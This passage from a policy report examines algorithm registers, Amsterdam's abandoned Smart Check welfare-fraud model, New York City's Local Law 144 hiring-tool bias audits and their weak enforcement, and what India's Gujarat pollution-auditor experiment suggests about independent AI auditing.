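- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the kinds of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they could suffer;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

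The deployer sends the results on a standard form to a national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database, although entries about policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. A bank does not have to publish a summary, so its customers may never see its assessment.

Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, a bad assessment result does not by itself stop deployment. The deployer must notify the authority but does not need its approval, and the article sets no level of risk that would rule a system out. The authority has separate powers to investigate a system that endangers fundamental rights and to order its correction or withdrawal. A frank assessment could therefore lead to action, which gives the deployer a reason to be less frank. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire is cruder, but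 a high score automatically brings extra duties.

### What the registers list

The Netherlands has one of the largest public registers of government algorithms. According to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), the register held 1,421 descriptions in April 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, and 513 organisations had joined by June. That is fewer than three descriptions per organisation.

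The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many algorithms the government uses. In December 2024 the Open State Foundation (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, estimated that the register covered only 2% of government algorithms with a significant impact. The register had 675 entries a few weeks later, according to a letter from the Dutch government to parliament, and has roughly doubled since. If the foundation's estimate was about right and the newer entries are of the same kind, coverage is still only around 4%.

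In 2025 the Dutch government told parliament that the tax and customs services would register their algorithms that year, but that the benefits office, which was at the centre of the childcare benefits scandal, would not finish registering its own until 2026. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that municipalities' entries are often incomplete and that algorithms bought from suppliers are a blind spot. The title describes the government's framework for responsible algorithm use as often a "paper reality", and many officials find the framework too complex or have never heard of it.

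The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that government bodies fill in and publish about the algorithmic tools they use. It has a short section for general readers and a longer one on the tool's data, technical design and risks. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025. Making the template compulsory does not ensure a complete register if departments face no consequences when they fail to publish records.

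New York City publishes an annual inventory of algorithmic tools, as local law requires. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools that 19 agencies used in 2025. Another 39 agencies reported none. In 2022, 11 agencies reported 31 tools. A tool belongs on the list only if it uses machine learning or a similar method and helps make decisions that materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or other interests.

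One entry describes a model that the city's child-welfare agency uses to help allocate 100 housing vouchers. The model ranks families by how likely they are to apply and qualify for a homeless shelter within a year, and a service provider meets each family before offering a voucher. The agency trained the model on 140,242 records and tested it on another 34,508. The entry doesn't include the test results, so readers can't tell how often the model is wrong. It also doesn't compare groups of families or explain how a family could ask for a review.

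### New York's incomplete inventory

The New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, has examined New York City's use of AI twice. The earlier audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and looked closely at four agencies. Agencies reported 23 tools for 2020, but the city published only 16, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). Tools in a pilot phase could go undisclosed. The education department had not reported AI software that planned lessons for individual pupils. The buildings department did not know what AI its approved façade inspectors used, because it did not consider that its responsibility.

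None of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking the purpose or results of its tools. The police department pointed out that NIST, the federal standards agency, had evaluated its facial recognition software. The auditors found no evidence that the police had read the evaluation or decided how accurate the software needed to be.

DiNapoli's follow-up report of 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partly carried out each of his three 2023 recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to declare what they used, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Risk assessments were voluntary or advisory, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns. The city replied that its latest inventory listed a record number of tools. It did, but a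 longer list may reflect better reporting, greater use of AI or both, and it cannot show what agencies left out.

By the time of that report, the law already required the city to create a stronger body. In November 2025, the New York City Council (2025) described bills that provide for an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would analyse agencies' tools, take corrective action and publish a list of the systems it had assessed before deployment. City & State reports that the office was due by June 2026. By late summer, City Hall had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing more about the office's work.

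### Who uses the published information

The clearest example of an assessment reaching someone with a stake in a decision comes from Canada, where an immigration and refugee lawyer reads the published assessments to find out how the immigration agency's algorithms affect his clients. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes him in its account of a report by the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, on how the country's questionnaire developed. In New York, *AI and the City* (2026), a data story in the journal Vital City, used the annual inventory to chart the spread of the city's tools. The Dutch government acknowledges that other public bodies, regulators and researchers increasingly use its register, which is meant mainly for citizens.

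Nearly all of these readers are professionals. This isn't necessarily a failure, since one lawyer can use an assessment on behalf of many clients, but there is little sign that affected people consult registers themselves. In 2025, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation held four public sessions in Queens libraries about its inventory, and between 10 and 30 people came to each. The office added questions to the inventory as a result, including one about how much autonomy each tool has.

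Even a well-informed reader cannot test whether a system is fair from a register entry alone. Amsterdam put its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, on the Dutch register in spring 2023. Reporters had asked the city for the model's code and data that January, and what we know in detail about what went wrong comes from that request.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, caseworkers read every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the software would send fewer people to investigators and select them more accurately, saving an estimated €2.4 million a year.

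Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project together. Their account, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), lists an unusually thorough set of precautions. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual inputs. The model used 15 characteristics of the applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city also ran bias tests and a human rights assessment, and consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved.

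The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council called for the whole experiment to end, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

Engineers trained Amsterdam's welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any prejudices that had shaped those investigations. The city admitted that the label, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by nationality.

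| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

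That choice could still produce unfair results. In these data, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 26% of the Dutch applicants who needed none.

The city tried the original model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

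To correct the model, engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. But the city did not try to correct any other gap, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still be unfair to combinations of groups, such as migrant women.

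### The live pilot

The city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications between June and August 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The reporters also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city had not checked.

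Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The cut-off of 0.56 was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged about a tenth of applicants, and half of them were women, a 22% gap between the sexes could easily arise at random in a group of this size. The reporters were also limited in what they could verify. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran their tests itself and returned totals. The city also could not reproduce all of its own earlier results.

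The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to defend a biased algorithm to the council. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Two readings of the case

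Critics regard Smart Check as proof that responsible-AI methods cannot make such a system fair. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* emphasises that the city followed all the usual advice and still ended up with a biased and ineffective model. However, a three-month test of one badly calibrated model cannot show that no welfare model could ever be fair. De Zwart goes further, objecting to judging citizens' future behaviour from data about the past, however well the model performs. The pilot cannot settle that objection because it concerns what a government may do to people.

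The more favourable reading is that Amsterdam tested an idea, found that it did not work and dropped it before it could harm many people. Other governments' experience supports this reading. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and it suspended the system only after outsiders had exposed it. France's family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam, by contrast, measured its model's errors on real applications, and an official accountable to elected councillors acted on the results.

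The favourable reading is stronger, but even under it the assessments the city made in advance deserve little credit. The bias test on the corrected model, the human rights assessment and the experts' approval all supported going ahead. The people the system would score had objected more than a year before the pilot but had no power to stop it. Some applicants then faced investigation because of a model the city abandoned months later.

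Stopping the pilot did not make welfare checks fair either, because applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. According to the Pulitzer Center account, Amsterdam promised to study human bias in the process but has postponed the study several times.

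## Bias audits in practice: New York City's Local Law 144

Amsterdam's officials chose to test Smart Check for bias, but New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires employers who use certain kinds of hiring software to have it audited for bias every year and to publish the results. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial software. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, and researchers have since examined what employers published and how the city enforced the law.

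### What employers have to do

An employer or employment agency may use a covered tool to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. Before using it, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The tool's maker has no duties under the law, although it may commission an audit for its customers to use.

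The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, decided in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) that employers need not offer one. A candidate who objects to the software can therefore request an alternative, be refused, and have to choose between accepting the software and not applying.

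A first violation costs an employer up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The total could be higher if the city also counted each candidate who received no notice as a separate violation. The law provides no compensation for rejected applicants, but they keep their right to sue under discrimination law.

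### Which tools the law covers

The council's definition is broad. It takes in any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring. DCWP had to decide what "substantially assist" meant, and after two rounds of public comment it settled on a narrow reading. The law applies only if the employer does one of the following:

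- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person.

Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses the software as well as on what the software does. Suppose two employers use the same CV-ranking tool to help choose whom to interview. The first gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and gives experience and a recruiter's opinion 30% each. The second gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each. Only the first employer needs an audit, although a low score could keep an applicant from getting an interview at either company.

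Nobody outside the company can see those weights. Employers don't have to register their tools or explain why they decided that the law does not apply to them. Tools that search a database of CVs or invite people to apply are also exempt, because the people they pass over have not yet applied for a specific job.

### What the auditor calculates

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

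Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in this example is exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.78 if the software had selected one fewer woman. The rule is only a rule of thumb, and neither ratio would establish whether there was unlawful discrimination.

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This method can miss a large disparity among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the auditor reports a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

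Auditors must compare the sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. The combinations can expose disparities that separate checks of sex and race miss. However, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors do not have to compare results by age or disability.

The law sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. DCWP's rule includes a worked example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which White applicants have a ratio of 0.58 and Asian women a ratio of 0.33. The agency presents these figures as an illustration of a properly completed audit. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the result. Employers must still obey discrimination law,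 which a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces.

The required calculations also do not test whether "culture fit" is related to job performance, so such an audit would not identify a badly chosen label like the one in the hospital software.

### When nobody knows an applicant's sex or race

Many applicants do not tell employers their sex or race. Auditors have to leave these applicants out of the calculations and report how many there were. DCWP also bars auditors from inferring the missing details, for example with software. This keeps wrong guesses out of the audit, but it can exclude enough applicants to change the result.

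Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much the gap could matter. They assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to a single group and calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that group could have had:

selected ÷ (known + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (known + missing)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected everyone with missing information, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected all of them. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most-selected group gives the bounds on the impact ratio.

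Suppose 50 more people apply in the earlier example and none of them states their sex. The table shows what could happen to the women's ratio if the men's selection rate stays at 50%.

| Assumption about the 50 applicants | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the city requires | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, none selected | 40/150 = 27% | 0.53 |
| All women, all selected | 90/150 = 60% | 1.20 |
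| Half women, none of those selected | 40/125 = 32% | 0.64 |
| Half women, all of those selected | 65/125 = 52% | 1.04 |

The published figure of 0.80 could come from software that selects women at about half the rate of men, or from software that favours women. A ratio above 1 means that women are selected most often, so the city's formula would give women a ratio of 1 and men a ratio of 0.83. The range would be slightly wider, from 0.52 to 1.30, if some of the 50 could be men and the men's rate could change too.

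These figures are limits rather than estimates, since it's unlikely that every applicant who left the question blank was a woman, and very unlikely that the software also rejected every one of them. For the last two rows, Gerchick and colleagues used a milder assumption, that the missing applicants divide between groups in the same proportions as everyone else. Even then, the women's ratio could be as low as 0.64.

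### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations, containing 116 audits that each covered one tool and one type of job. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Some employers erased earlier results by posting the next year's audit at the same web address.

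The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report they cite found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, although much of that software may fall outside DCWP's definition.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios appeared in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none in the overall comparison of men with women. The researchers also counted the comparisons by race and by race and sex individually, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of them. In 41% of those with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

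Some of that 53% may be due to chance, because small groups can easily produce low ratios. If a tool selected people by tossing a coin, it would have about a 13% chance of picking seven or fewer from a group of 20 applicants, which would put the group below four-fifths of a 50% selection rate. An audit with 14 groups of that size would have about an 86% chance of including at least one such result. Chance is a much less likely explanation for low ratios in large groups, but a count of audits with at least one low ratio doesn't show whether the groups were large or small.

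Missing demographic data could also hide a disparity. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits, and in several the people left out far outnumbered those included. Among audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants had belonged to the group in question. Under a milder, more realistic assumption, the figure was 28%, and those ratios were too uncertain to show that a tool satisfied the four-fifths rule.

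Over half of the audits (54%) contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. These auditors had divided by a different group's rate, often because auditors disagreed about which groups were eligible for comparison. This can make results look better. If the highest rate is 60% but the auditor divides by 50%, a group selected at 45% gets a ratio of 0.90 instead of 0.75.

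#### Other employers' applicants and random numbers

An employer can publish an audit that contains very little information about its own hiring. DCWP lets software companies pool data from several customers, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The agency sets no minimum for each employer's share of the data and does not require the customers to have been hiring for similar jobs.

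Suppose a vendor pools 10,000 job applications, half from men and half from women, including 100 applications to one employer. The other employers select half of the men and half of the women. This employer selects 25 of its 50 men and 10 of its 50 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.4. The ratio for the pooled data is 0.99, and the employer can post that figure on its careers page.

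Gerchick and colleagues found that audit reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all about tools made by the vendor HireVue, seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. The rules may allow this, but readers could rarely tell how much of an audit described the employer that had posted it.

When there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, auditors may use test data, and DCWP has set no requirements for its quality. About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random-number generator. Random scores fall above the median about half the time in every group, so such an audit tends to produce ratios near 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

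In 86% of the audits, the researchers also could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not identify the type of job. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, but the city's rules do not require them to announce that.

Even so, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its tests even when it lacked demographic data for most of the people assessed. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

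### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues examined the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The employers came mainly from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both.

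The students found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but this does not show that those employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way that DCWP's definition excludes. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, or posted them somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation because only the employer knows whether it needed one.

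The researchers wrote to employers to check their results, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits the students had missed. The students often found the searches frustrating, and when they could not find an audit, they had typically clicked through 17 or more pages. One employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

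An employer may also have a good financial reason not to publish an audit. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fine. In a companion study led by Lara Groves, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed a published audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They could not find out why, and the employer may have just stopped using the tool.

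This would help to explain why the audits Wright and colleagues found looked so favourable. They report that 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, though they also count nine low ratios among 386, which would make it nearly 98%. Yet auditors in the companion study thought that many, perhaps most, hiring tools on the market would break the four-fifths rule.

The 96% figure and the finding by Gerchick and colleagues that 53% of audits contained a ratio below 0.8 can both be true, because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. If 4% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 61% of audits with the full 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. If only nine in 386 were low, the share would be about 42%. These figures are only a rough guide, since real audits often omit small groups and low ratios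 probably cluster in certain tools. The two studies also used different samples, and Wright and colleagues had only 13 distinct reports from the law's first months.

Headlines about the law can give different impressions depending on which figure they use. A vendor can accurately say that nearly all ratios are above the threshold, while a critic can accurately say that most audits include at least one ratio below it. Both figures exclude employers that published nothing.

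### How the city enforced the law

DCWP mostly waited for complaints. In June 2025, its then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told a city council committee that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. She said the agency had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

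The State Comptroller, whose auditors had already criticised the city's inventory of its own AI tools, published an audit in December 2025 of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

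Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had rarely followed its own investigation procedures or consulted the technical experts available to it at the city's technology office.

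The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. DCWP was therefore checking companies that had at least tried to comply, or wanted to appear to. An employer that used a covered tool but published no audit would not have been on the lists.

Complaints were unlikely to fill that gap. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number of real complaints at two in two years. The source is weak, but the figure is consistent with Mayuga's testimony and with Timko and Schmidt's description of the volume as extremely low.

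Even if the helpline worked perfectly, few applicants would be able to complain. DCWP asks them for the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who received no notice will usually not know that software ranked her, let alone what it was called. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying.

DCWP replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to provide clearer instructions for complaints, improve training, review published audits more thoroughly, and use interviews and tool demonstrations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

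Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city would not need a new law to look for employers that publish nothing, although it would need staff.

### A more aggressive agency in 2026

DCWP's leadership changed soon after the audit, when Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and appointed Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as commissioner. The department's first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In September the city announced a record $131.5 million recovery from DoorDash for delivery workers (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor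 Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026). That is about 240 times the theoretical maximum yearly penalty that Wright and colleagues calculated for an employer violating Local Law 144.

Hiring software is getting more attention. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's autumn AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) described a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

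No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026. DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no enforcement action in August. The agency may have issued warnings or reached private settlements, which might leave no public record. But employers have had no visible penalty to learn from in more than three years.

### The case for the law

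Supporters can fairly point out that New York acted before almost anyone else. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law a first in the nation, and CBS News reported at the outset that other cities and states were expected to follow. Before the law took effect, outsiders seldom saw any figures on how a commercial hiring tool treated different groups. By late 2024, researchers could compare audits of tools from 22 vendors by 11 auditing firms. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but agree that it has increased public information and created opportunities for auditors.

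Researchers relied on published audits to find even the embarrassing faults. They discovered that one auditor had used random numbers by reading the report's explanation of where its data came from. Many of the faults can be fixed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, that the agency keep every audit in one public collection, and that auditors report bounds for missing data and test the cut-offs employers actually use. Registration could reduce null compliance, but only if the law also stopped employers from deciding privately that their tools were exempt.

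Neither study could detect fixes that vendors made before an audit, or tools that employers dropped after reading a private report. The studies also could not detect employers that kept a biased tool but reduced the official weight of its score so that the law would not apply.

Supporters can therefore show that the law has produced better information, but they can still only hope that it makes hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or merely made it harder to monitor, because nobody knows how many employers use covered tools or what the unpublished audits contain. One company did tell them that it had changed its behaviour by choosing not to use automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, although it used them elsewhere. It therefore had no audit to publish. People went back to judging its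 New York applicants, and the law does not require anyone to measure selection rates for human decisions.

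## Who audits, with what access and against what standard

Employers and software vendors choose and pay the auditors who examine hiring tools under New York's Local Law 144, so an auditor who reports unfavourable results may lose a client. The usual labels for audits reflect the auditor's ties to the organisation. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, a contractor it hires does so, and in a third-party audit, an outsider with no ties to it does. Economists often use "third-party" more loosely, for any outside auditor, even one the audited company pays.

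### Independence: the pollution auditors of Gujarat

Strong experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor had to visit three times a year to measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

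Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

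Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, a randomly chosen 233 of these plants came under new rules, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

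- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

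Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their dust readings at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. A reading slightly under the limit shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the repeat measurements.

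Under the new rules, that gap shrank by about 80%, to roughly five points. Auditors still placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings, so some false reporting continued. Fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year, and they reported more violations at the plants where they had been assigned at random. It is therefore unlikely that the new rules had simply attracted more honest or more skilled auditors.

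Plants under the new rules then polluted less. When Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audit visits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

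The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reductions came mainly from plants far above the limits. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. An owner who expected an accurate report therefore had a reason to cut pollution before the regulator read it.

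The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers introduced them for every auditor under the new rules at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Repeat checks, for example, would have less effect if a factory could still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it.

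### What carries over to AI

Auditors hired by employers have almost the same conflict of interest. A city agency could charge employers a fee, assign them auditors and pay those auditors itself. Repeat checks might even be easier than in Gujarat, because a second auditor can rerun a calculation on the same saved records, whereas smoke disperses before anyone can measure it again. Such checks would quickly have caught the New York auditors who divided by the wrong group's selection rate.

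Gujarat's pollution auditors had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way of measuring it. New York sets no minimum impact ratio for hiring tools, and two honest auditors can disagree about which applicants to compare or which cut-off to test. A second auditor given the same misleading data by an employer will repeat the first auditor's mistake. Pollution is itself harmful, so a lower reading is good for people living nearby, but a better impact ratio does not show whether the software judged any particular applicant correctly.

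The threat of penalties carries over least well to AI audits. The Gujarat regulator could close a factory and sometimes cut off its power, while New York had announced no fine under Local Law 144 after three years. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other sectors. A reform that copied only the random assignment of auditors might produce more truthful AI audits that nobody acted on. It would also do little about truthful audits that rest on missing data or a badly chosen label.

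### Access: what an auditor can see

An auditor can learn only what can be found in the available data. For example, an auditor's conclusion about the hospital software described earlier, which ranked patients for extra care, can change considerably with the level of access.

An auditor who had only the software's outputs and each patient's race could have compared selection rates, but would have found no disadvantage for Black patients. They made up about 12% of the patients in that study but 17.7% of those the software automatically marked for the programme, so it marked them at about one and a half times the rate of White patients.

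Individual medical records would have shown an auditor the bias against Black patients, but to find its cause, the auditor would also have needed to know what the developers had trained the model to predict.

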